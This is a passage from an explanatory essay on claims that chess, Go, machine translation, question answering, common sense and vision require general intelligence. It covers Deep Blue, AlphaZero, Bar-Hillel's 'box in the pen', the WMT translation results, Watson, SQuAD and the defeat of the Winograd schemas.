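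Hut had predicted a hundred years, and it took less than nineteen. In an article the Deccan Herald carried after the match, the reporter who had quoted Hut recalled writing about why humans would long remain the champions. His stronger claim was half right. AlphaGo did have to recognise subtle patterns that nobody could put into rules, but it could do so only in Go. A prediction by Fotland was also half right. The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) quotes him as saying that a strong Go program would teach more than a chess program about making computers think like people. AlphaGo quickly picked out the moves that deserved attention, much as a strong player does, but it could not explain a move or learn another game.

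### What AlphaZero removed and what it kept

AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so its skill might have depended on human intelligence. DeepMind tested this with AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from games against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). It used one network both to select moves and to evaluate positions, and dropped the quick playouts and the hand-made descriptions of the board. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

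AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program plays a whole game using a search guided by its current network. The search chooses better moves than the network would alone, and AlphaZero's builders then train the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats for millions of games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

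AlphaZero had no opening library, built-in piece values or human games to copy. It still used search and the exact rules, so it could work out the position after any move and who had won at the end. It played about 44 million practice games to learn chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day 12,000 years. The method was general, but it had to train a separate network for each type of game, so the resulting players were narrow.

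### Changed minds

Hofstadter gave up his claim before any machine had met its terms. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match, he told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but Deep Blue had found a way to bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. He now set music and literature apart instead, saying that they had emotional depths chess lacked and that it would be terrible if a computer created them at an artistic level. Davis likewise considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved" while Kasparov was still ahead, since it was already clear that a slightly faster machine would beat him.

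In a later profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter dismissed Deep Blue with "so what?" because its play revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a board. He had said plainly what he used to believe and that he no longer believed it, which people who move goalposts seldom do, although his dismissal may look like the AI effect and his move from chess to music does fit that pattern.

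McDermott drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with flight. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. If a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, we call it insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a program that made them one by one would look as blind as Deep Blue. McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, and added that real intelligence requires breadth. Simon went further and said that Deep Blue thinks, since it discards useless possibilities as people do.

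The philosopher John Searle told the same reporter in 1996 that all this was baloney. He said chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. That can't explain why Deep Blue won, because the same is true of Go, where Deep Blue's method was useless, and Shannon had shown that no computer could find the best move in chess by working through every game. Deep Blue won because a rough evaluation combined with a deep search is good enough for chess, which nobody could have known from the rules.

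### Two possible lessons

One could conclude that chess never needed general intelligence, even in people, and that Hofstadter mistook a specialised skill for a general one. William Chase and Simon found in *Perception in Chess* (1973) that a master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct much more of it than a novice could, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master's advantage came from knowing chess positions, not from a better memory.

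That experiment, however, tests the skill masters have after years of practice, not how they acquired it. People learn chess from books and teachers, discuss their losses, and change their plans when they learn something about an opponent. Davis attributed Kasparov's 1996 victory to the last of these. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploited them. It is therefore more likely that people use general intelligence to become and remain strong players, and that a machine can reach the same strength another way.

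John McCarthy thought that relying on computing power to win at chess had served science poorly. In a review on the SWI-Prolog website, he recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the fruit fly of AI, and complained that the field had behaved like geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. He argued that programs would need some features of human play to solve problems harder than chess, and that early chess programs had two of these features until programmers replaced thought with computing power. If he was right, Newell, Shaw and Simon made a more interesting mistake than Hofstadter, since a machine could win at chess without bringing its builders much closer to the core of human intellect.

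On this view, general intelligence mainly saves people practice and calculation. They become strong at chess after thousands of games and choose a move after considering dozens of positions, whereas AlphaZero trained on millions of games and Deep Blue searched billions of positions per move. Both systems could manage without human efficiency because a program can check the result of a chess game exactly and with little computation. On a task without such a check, a narrow system would need some other substitute for general intelligence, and neither chess nor Go gives any reason to think one exists.

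## Machine translation

Translation has no exact automatic check like those of chess and Go, and the case for pessimism was stronger than it had been for chess. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued in detail in 1960 that computers would not match human translators. People who later called translation AI-complete relied on much the same reasoning.

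### The box in the pen

In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) listed what a good translator of a novel needs, including native command of the target language, knowledge of the author's background, and imagination. According to Time's *Science* pages, he had given up hope of machines translating literature and was aiming at technical prose. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that a machine working alone could not translate even very simple prose as well as a qualified translator.

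His example was "The box was in the pen." It comes from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing implement and an enclosure where small children play. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who knows English well sees at once that "pen" means a playpen here, and a translator has to know this to choose the right word in another language.
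2. Readers see it because they know the relative sizes of writing pens, toy boxes and playpens. The neighbouring words do not settle the matter.
3. No dictionary or program gave a machine this knowledge. To cover every sentence of the kind, the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
4. Nobody could supply one, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them and do not store them.
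5. Sentences like this turn up at least sometimes, so a machine that fails on them needs a human editor to match a qualified translator.

The weakest step in Bar-Hillel's argument is the one from infinitely many facts to an impossible encyclopedia. He granted that a machine might be able to draw the same inferences about chairs, but objected that nobody had yet made a serious proposal for getting it to draw them when a person would. That was true in 1960, but it doesn't support his claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could interpret the sentence. He was more careful elsewhere, admitting that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and that a whole article might contain none. He also ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation only for the foreseeable future.

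He also warned against measuring progress by the number of ambiguities removed. Multiplying the options for each word might give a twenty-word Russian sentence tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that cut these to about eighty would have eliminated nearly all of them, but four words could still have three options each (3⁴ = 81), and resolving those four may take many times the effort already spent.

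Researchers disagreed about Bar-Hillel's argument. Oettinger (1963) broadly accepted it and blamed "overzealous propagandists" for the hopes that Bar-Hillel attacked. Margaret Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, had already answered an earlier version. Since Bar-Hillel could clearly construct many more such sentences, she proposed to look for their common features and deal with those. She also defended the lower target of fully automatic but only "reasonably idiomatic" translation.

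The claim that translation is AI-complete shares Bar-Hillel's premises about knowledge but not his conclusion. If translating well may require any fact a person knows, and the ability to infer more, then a good translator must have much of what makes people generally intelligent. The premises don't fully support this conclusion, because a machine could know and infer a great deal without being able to plan a journey or learn a trade.

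### Four methods and one sentence

The early programs looked words up in a dictionary and applied hand-written rules. A programmer could add a rule that "pen" means a playpen whenever "toy" appears nearby, but Bar-Hillel expected any such rule to fail on the next example. Some researchers hoped to use a thesaurus, which groups words by topic, and pick the sense that shares a topic with its neighbours. This works for "The pen was in the inkstand", but Bar-Hillel pointed out that it picks the writing implement in "The inkstand was in the pen" too, which is wrong. Rules are still used for some languages with little translated text. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a conference programme, lists a Northern Sámi system built by combining dictionaries and adapting existing rules.

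Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to replace rules with counts from texts that people had already translated, such as parliamentary records. To translate an English sentence e into French, their kind of program looks for the French sentence f with the highest value of

P(f) · P(e | f)

P(f) is the estimated probability of f as a piece of French, based on how often short sequences of words occur. P(e | f) is the estimated probability of the English sentence given the French one, based on the translated texts. Later versions counted phrases as well as single words. With this method, the translation of "pen" depends on the phrases in the training texts. If "in the pen" came mostly from stories about farm animals, the program would translate the "pen" in the sentence about John's box as an animal enclosure, which is nearly right, but it might make the same choice in a sentence about ink in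 a pen. Bar-Hillel's full report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising the overestimation of statistics.

Neural networks began to displace phrase counting in commercial services in about 2016. They represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and use a procedure called attention to adjust each vector in the light of other words. In the transformer, the design behind most current systems, the weight that "pen" gives to word j is

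exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is a vector computed from "pen", kⱼ is one computed from word j, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over all the words. If q · kⱼ / √d is 2 for "box" and 0 for "was", then "box" gets about seven times as much weight as "was". The network combines information from all the words in these proportions into a new vector for "pen", which may be closer to the vectors for enclosures. The vectors also encode word order, so the network can treat the two inkstand sentences differently. Whether it does depends on what it learned from its training texts about which things fit inside which.

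Large language models also use attention, but they learn from far more text, most of it never translated. Children's stories and furniture catalogues contain plenty of evidence about the sizes of toy boxes and playpens. Using this evidence improves a model's next-word predictions, so training reinforces it without anyone having to enter facts about playpens. Many of these models can also process a whole document at once, so they can use an earlier mention that the box belongs to a child, which a system that translates one sentence at a time would miss.

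### The 2018 parity dispute

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a combination of neural networks had matched professional translators. They used a public test set of about 2,000 sentences from news articles. Bilingual raters saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and scored the translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and a new set of professional translations both averaged close to 69. The researchers defined parity as having no statistically significant difference and limited the claim to news in this language pair.

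Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk suspected that judging sentences one at a time hid the machine's mistakes. If a program translates a person's name in two different ways, for example, each sentence may look fine on its own. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), they asked professional translators to choose between unlabelled translations, one by Microsoft's system and one by a human. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine 50 per cent of the time and the human 41 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance. For whole articles, the figures were 37 per cent for the machine and 52 per cent for the human. On fluency, the translators preferred the human translation even in single sentences, by 51 per cent to 32, and the machine's share fell to 22 per cent for whole articles.

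*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral and colleagues, found another problem with the test set. About half of its "Chinese" sentences were translations of English journalism. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so these sentences were easier for the machine to translate back into English. When the two halves were analyzed separately, raters ranked the human translations significantly higher for sentences first written in Chinese, but showed no significant preference for those first written in English. Professional translators were also better than non-experts at distinguishing human from machine translations.

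Together, the two replies showed that the system's apparent equality with human translators depended on judging sentences in isolation and partly on unusually easy source text, though neither denied that the system was very good.

### Language models, dedicated systems and people

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison of systems. Its latest published results avoid both 2018 problems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used only texts first written in the source language and had annotators judge passages in the context of their documents. They deliberately chose difficult news articles, social media posts and speech. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100.

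Google's general-purpose language model Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. In 10 of those, it matched or beat the human reference, a translation commissioned from a professional agency. The human references ranked in the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them.

Dedicated systems did less well, though the gap varied. NLLB is a network that Meta built only for translation, and "online service B" is a commercial translation service that the organisers kept anonymous. Annotators scored translations from English as follows:

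| Into | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Online service B | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 67.2 | 75.6 |

The best specialised translators were themselves language models, trained further for translation. Two of them, Algharb and Shy-hunyuan-MT, scored about 88 from English into Chinese, ahead of Gemini at 83.8 and the human reference at 82.1. Shy-hunyuan-MT is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

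These rankings do not show that machines now translate better than the best human translators. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' work may not have had the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets, and that annotators may simply have preferred a different style. Annotators who scored the same English-to-Chinese control passages agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. The Serbian result looks more reliable. A translation researcher re-examined 40 documents and again found Gemini clearly better than the human reference, though the human translator had produced slightly more exceptionally idiomatic passages.

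WMT will present its next findings in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. They may be less useful for judging parity with human translators, because any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or that the organisers have selected and reviewed automatically (WMT, 2026).

### Where quality is still poor

Translation into languages with little written material can be very bad. The best system in 2025 scored 9.8 out of 100 when translating from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, and several systems produced Swahili instead. Kocmi and colleagues call the results largely unusable. But the human reference scored only 9.6, so the references or the ratings were probably flawed too. Gemini's score also fell to 60.6 for Egyptian Arabic, compared with 78.5 for the human reference. Systems often wrote formal standard Arabic when the task called for the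 Egyptian variety.

Literary text, which Bar-Hillel had thought hopeless for machine translation, received the highest scores of any text type. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story published online, the organisers had not selected it for difficulty, and annotators who count errors may overlook a flat style.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages to find out what the strongest systems still get wrong. Contributors supplied a correct translation and rules for recognising a bad one, and an example qualified only if nearly all the systems whose output they saw failed it. On a text-only selection of 911 examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37 to 44 per cent, depending on which language model applied the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28 to 36 per cent and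 Google Translate 1 to 4 per cent. NLLB passed 1 or 2 per cent, although contributors had not seen its output and so had not chosen examples for it to fail.

Because contributors searched for failures, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use and are more useful for showing which failures remain. The most common difficulties include metaphors, references to a particular culture, and words with several meanings, the last of which was Bar-Hillel's problem. Language models also make a mistake that older systems don't. When a text to be translated into French began with a note that the target language should be Japanese, most of them followed the note and wrote Japanese. Google Translate correctly translated the note into French.

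### What became of the premises

One of the benchmark's examples closely resembles Bar-Hillel's: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", refers to a woman, so a translator has to realise that people who hold a men's record are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote "sestry", the plural of the female form. Bar-Hillel was right that translating some sentences correctly requires using knowledge that neither a dictionary nor a grammar supplies.

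But the two language models almost certainly had the relevant fact, and either would probably answer correctly if asked whether a woman can hold the men's record. They failed to apply the fact without being prompted to. When Zouhar and colleagues showed language models the rules for each example, the average pass rate rose from 7.2 to 89.8 per cent, though much of that rise was to be expected because many of the rules give away the answer. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 12.9 per cent, which suggests that they seldom noticed where the difficulty lay. Bar-Hillel's remark about drawing inferences when a person would draw them has therefore held up better than his remark about the encyclopedia.

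He was wrong that a machine could not acquire the knowledge. He imagined programmers entering facts one by one, and he was right that they could never finish, but training on text made manual entry unnecessary. Nor did it matter that the facts were infinite, because a machine, like a person, can store a finite number and infer more. His forecast still held for more than half a century, much longer than those who expected success soon would have thought possible.

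The AI-completeness claim is harder to judge for translation than for chess, where Deep Blue was clearly not a general system because it could only play chess. The systems that now rival professional translators are either language models with many other abilities or specialised translators made from such models, so whether they refute the claim depends on whether language models count as general systems.

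## Question answering and common sense

Bar-Hillel's box-in-the-pen example showed that translation can require knowledge the text doesn't contain. Question answering can require knowledge of any subject. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that almost any task can be put as a question. A machine that answered every question as well as people do would therefore have most human abilities, which made question answering a natural candidate for AI-completeness.

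No test can include every question, so researchers have had to choose kinds of question that they could write in large numbers and mark easily. A machine may be able to answer one kind but not the others.

### Watson

IBM spent almost four years building Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which three contestants race to respond to clues on any subject and lose money for wrong answers. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, called the game a task "thought to require high levels of human intelligence". Watson dealt with each clue in four stages:

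1. It worked out what type of thing the clue asked for and whether to break the clue up. One clue asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. The program could look for the four countries first (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then for the one farthest north.
2. It searched a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works, with no connection to the internet, and extracted several hundred candidate answers, often the titles of articles. For about 85 per cent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If the search missed it, no later stage could recover it.
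3. Quick tests removed weak candidates. Watson then put each remaining candidate back into the clue and looked for evidence for or against the resulting statement. Many separate programs scored the candidates, some by checking whether a candidate was the right type of thing.
4. A statistical model combined the scores into an estimate of the chance that the best candidate was right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if this estimate was high enough.

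A wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns. If Watson's chance of being right is p, it earns an average of (2p − 1) times the clue's value by answering, which is a loss whenever p is below one half. Good confidence estimates are therefore valuable. A program that knows the answers to 40 clues in 100 could attempt 50 and get 40 right if its estimates were perfect, but only about 20 if they were useless.

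Ken Jennings, one of the best human players, won 74 games in a row in 2004, responding to 62 per cent of the clues on average and getting 92 per cent of those right. Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, recalled that Watson soundly defeated two champions, Jennings and Brad Rutter, before an audience at IBM on 14 January 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Watson also answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", where a person who had no idea of the answer would at least have guessed an American city. IBM explained that Watson had learned to give category titles little weight because they are often jokes.

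IBM intended Watson's underlying design for many kinds of question and had begun adapting it to medicine before the Jeopardy! match, but the results were disappointing. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors and then shelved it. In 2022, IBM sold much of its health business.

Watson's design suggests some of the reasons it transferred poorly from *Jeopardy!* to medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which some reference book usually contains, but the title of an article can't tell a doctor how to treat a patient with several illnesses. Watson's builders could also tune its confidence on old clues with known answers, whereas doctors may disagree about what would have been best for a past patient. IBM had already seen such programs transfer poorly, even between sets of quiz-like questions. Its earlier program PIQUANT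 answered about a third of the questions in a standard research evaluation, but only 13 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues after four weeks of adaptation.

### Questions that come with the facts

Watson had to find the relevant text before it could answer. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, released in 2016, removed that step. Each of its 107,785 questions comes with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer word for word. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit. If p is the share of the program's words that belong to the correct answer, and r is the share of the correct answer's words that the program gave, then

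F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the program replies "quarterback John Elway", its precision is 2/3, because two of its three words are in the correct answer, and its recall is 1, because it gave every word of that answer. F1 combines the two into a score of 0.8, or 80 per cent. By 2017 the best program had an average F1 of 84.7 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for people.

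Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that programs were matching the question to a sentence that resembled it. They tested this by adding a similar sentence to the passage that did not answer the question. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one program correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," it answered Jeff Dean.

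When Jia and Liang added a sentence containing a false answer to the end of each paragraph, the average score of sixteen programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4 per cent. This somewhat overstates the effect, because they tried up to five sentences per question and counted the worst result. With one sentence chosen at random, the programs averaged about 47 per cent, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2. Training one program on altered paragraphs raised its score on the original test from 34.8 to 70.4. But it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning and changed the false answers, so it had probably learned little more than to ignore the last sentence.

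In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba slightly exceeded the human exact-match score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), a second version of the test added questions that could not be answered from the accompanying paragraph, which made it harder to succeed by picking the likeliest-looking phrase.

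Weston and colleagues had already tried another way to make programs do more than match words. They simulated a tiny world of people, rooms and objects, with a vocabulary of about 150 words, and used it to generate twenty kinds of question. One story includes the sentences "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football", along with one about Bob going to the kitchen. To answer "Where is the football?", a program has to combine the first two facts, because the sentence about the football doesn't mention a place.

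A program needed 95 per cent accuracy to pass a task. With 1,000 training questions per task, a standard neural network passed none. The best program passed sixteen, although Weston and colleagues had marked the relevant sentences in its training data. It answered only 36 per cent of questions correctly when it had to find a route between rooms.

Despite its title, "Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" presented its twenty tasks only as prerequisites for understanding language. A program that failed one would probably fail at real tasks requiring the same kind of reasoning, but a program that passed all twenty might still be far from full reasoning. In late 2016 a group that included Weston and Bordes reported a network that passed all twenty, given 10,000 training questions for each. This did not refute any claim of AI-completeness, because tasks such as tracking a football through a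 world with a 150-word vocabulary don't require general intelligence.

### Winograd schemas

Everyday questions leave out most of the facts needed to answer them, which SQuAD and the toy tasks supply. *Using Thought-Provoking Children's Questions to Drive Artificial Intelligence Research* (2015) describes fact-based question answering as "mostly solved", but questions from a children's magazine, such as why every key doesn't open every lock, as far beyond the systems of the time. Those systems lacked common sense, the knowledge of objects and people that speakers rarely state.

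The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test of common sense that was easy to mark, so he proposed Winograd schemas, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. He developed the test with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis. The best-known schema begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Readers see this at once because they know that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

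The pairing was meant to defeat statistical tricks. Examiners use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or the more common one, would give the same answer to both sentences, so it has an even chance of being right. To do better, it must use the word that differs between them. The rules also excluded pairs in which that word gives the answer away by association. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

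Davis wrote most of the Winograd schemas, at about three an hour. The standard collection has 273 sentences, on which people scored 92 to 97 per cent in two studies. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in the only formal contest, held in 2016, scored 58 per cent on a related set of pronoun questions. In 2019 a program scored 90.1 per cent on the schemas themselves.

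### How the schemas fell

Language models provided the breakthrough. In the simplest method, a program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two results:

P("… because the trophy is too large") and P("… because the suitcase is too large")

A language model can answer a Winograd schema by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun and picking the noun that makes the sentence more probable. This method scored 63.7 per cent in 2018. Larger models did better, especially after training on similar problems. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent in *WinoGrande* (2019) by training an existing language model on about 40,000 new problems. In 2020 GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 88.3 per cent without special training on schemas.

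Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that their own program had acquired common sense. They suspected it was exploiting artefacts, accidental patterns in the questions that give away the answers. In one original schema, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs more often than trees, so a program can answer correctly by word association alone. *Back to Square One* (2021) reports 37 such sentences out of 273. That is too few to explain the result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only about 57 per cent.

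Other artefacts are harder to see. In one of the new problems, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can match "exciting" to what the monkey loves and "dull" to what he ignores without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. One such problem is harmless, but a program trained on thousands of them can learn the pattern.

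To remove these patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues used a language model to convert each problem into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 simple classifiers, which could only add up weighted numbers, on random samples of the problems and tested them on the rest. A problem became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the classifiers tested on it got it right. They discarded up to 500 of the easiest candidates and repeated the process until few candidates remained. This reduced the collection from about 44,000 problems to 12,282. On the filtered test, the best program scored 79.1 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. When trained on only about 800 problems, the program scored 59.4 per cent.

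The gap soon closed, with a system called UNICORN scoring 91.3 per cent in 2021. Kocijan and colleagues also found that many filtered problems were still flawed. In one, the reader must decide whether tables or tablecloths were square, though the sentence has already mentioned round tables and square tablecloths. Later scores are hard to interpret too. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, lower than UNICORN's score, although GPT-4 could do many things that UNICORN could not. Training for a test can evidently affect the score more than the breadth of a system's abilities does.

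### What the authors concluded

Davis and Morgenstern, but not Levesque, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which concludes that they were wrong to assume that resolving the challenge's pronouns requires common sense. People may use common sense to do it, but it doesn't follow that a machine must. The paper describes this defeat as more sobering than those at chess and Go, because most people play those games poorly and are no less intelligent for it, whereas nearly everyone has common sense.

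Several colleagues had warned that programs would solve the Winograd schemas. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that a prize would attract clever engineers, who would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Hofstadter had been wrong about chess in 1979, but he was right about the schemas. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve them. Vid Kocijan built one of the first programs to do much better than chance while he was a graduate student.

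The Winograd Schema Challenge did not require programs to explain their answers, because there seemed to be no clear way to mark explanations. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" suggests that this may have hastened the defeat, but that requiring explanations would probably have led instead to a paper about how hard they were to mark. It argues that people and machines can often learn to do well on an easily marked test without being especially good at the subject. It also expresses doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately.

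The case that the Winograd schemas are a flawed test is stronger than the case that language models lack common sense. A score of 90 per cent might mean that the schemas do not require common sense, or that the models had acquired some. *Back to Square One* supports the first reading. It found that scores dropped significantly under stricter conditions, and it attributed the earlier high scores to lenient marking, artefacts, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. Marking each sentence separately is lenient, for instance, because the two sentences in a pair differ by a word that changes the answer, and a program that ignores this word still gets one of them right. It would score zero if it had to get both right.

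But much of their evidence that machines lacked common sense came from mistakes by systems that are now several years old. They suggested free-form questions about a long document and new tasks explained in words as better tests, and people now use language models for both every day. Those models still fail to apply facts they have, as with the nurses who hold a men's record, so the authors may be right that common sense remains unreliable in machines, but it is much harder to argue that machines have none.

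### Humanity's Last Exam

As language models improved, test designers moved from common-sense questions to specialist ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was a response to models scoring over 90 per cent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Its organisers intended it to be the last broad academic test of questions with definite answers. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the exam has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, some with images, written by experts in fields from topology to linguistics.

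When the exam appeared in January 2025, the best models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 per cent without tools and 45.8 per cent when it could search the web and run code. Later models have done better. The score without tools is the better measure of what a model has learned. Using tools is closer to how a specialist works, but a search may turn up a published answer.

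A model that did well on this exam would have learned a great deal, but the exam tests a different ability from the schemas. Most people have general intelligence but could answer almost none of the questions, so a high score cannot be necessary for general intelligence. It is not clearly sufficient either, since every question already has an answer that its author knows.

### What the tests left out

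IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* agreed to exclude from Watson's contest all clues that required instructions from the host. These clues came closest to testing what the AI-completeness claim was about. On the ordinary programme, the host sometimes explains a new kind of puzzle, and a person can start playing after one sentence of explanation. In one such puzzle, contestants had to split a word into two postal abbreviations and name the states, so "Vain" gave Virginia and Indiana. Watson's contest also excluded clues that used pictures or sound.

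That exclusion was reasonable for a contest about factual questions, but taking on an unfamiliar task after a brief explanation is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. The other tests also fixed the form of the question in advance. In SQuAD, the answer was always in the paragraph, and every Winograd schema offered two nouns to choose between. Engineers could spend years on one form of question, as they had on chess, and narrow systems could succeed at it.

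Those successes are therefore weak evidence against the claim that answering *any* question as well as a person requires general intelligence. The schemas come closest to being the kind of failed claim that the track-record argument relies on, because their designers said beforehand that success would require common sense and later admitted they were wrong. But common sense is only part of general intelligence. Language models, which also made the translation claim hard to judge, now come closest to answering whatever people ask.

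## Recognising and describing images

Hofstadter overestimated what a machine would need to win at chess, but the best-known early mistake about vision was to underestimate the problem. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned for summer workers at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system". In July they would write programs to analyse pictures of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August they would move on to cigarette packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a system that named the objects in a picture by matching them with a stored vocabulary.

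According to a note attached to the xkcd web comic *Tasks* (2014), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a couple of undergraduates one summer to make a computer identify the objects in a scene. This exaggerates the plan. In his memo, Papert named eleven people and promised only part of a visual system. Even so, more than forty years passed before programs could reliably name everyday objects.

### Why a photograph is funny

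By the 1990s opinion had reversed, and both the Jargon File and Shapiro called vision AI-complete. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, used a photograph he found funny to show in detail why someone might think so. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, describes the photograph as showing President Barack Obama jokingly putting his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself in a university locker room.

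To get the joke, a viewer has to work out that some of the people are reflections in mirrors and that the aide is standing on a scale, which takes up only a few pixels. The viewer also has to know that pressing on a scale raises the reading. The aide cannot see Obama's foot, so the number will confuse him, and it may bother him too, since people are sensitive about their weight. The onlookers are smiling because they expect this reaction, and the scene is funnier because the person playing the prank is the president.

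Karpathy doubted that more data and a few more tricks would be enough to give a computer all this. He suspected that it would also need a body and years of experience of the world. This is close to an AI-completeness claim, though he was describing how a machine would have to learn, not how many other things it would have to be able to do. The photograph is no longer a good test, because his explanation of the joke has been on the web since 2012 and a model that explains it today may be repeating its training text.

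The xkcd comic concerned a much simpler task. A programmer says she can check within a few hours whether a photograph was taken in a national park, but will need "a research team and five years" to check whether it shows a bird. The caption calls such tasks "virtually impossible" but doesn't claim that they need general intelligence. It was also nearly out of date. According to explain xkcd's *1425*, a team that built a bird detector in response said the work had taken less than five years. On the comic's tenth anniversary, Willison (2024) called the task trivially easy in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*.

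### ImageNet

The change came from convolutional networks, a kind of neural network whose first layers look at a picture one small patch at a time. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. To apply a filter w at position (i, j) of a picture x, the network calculates

Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

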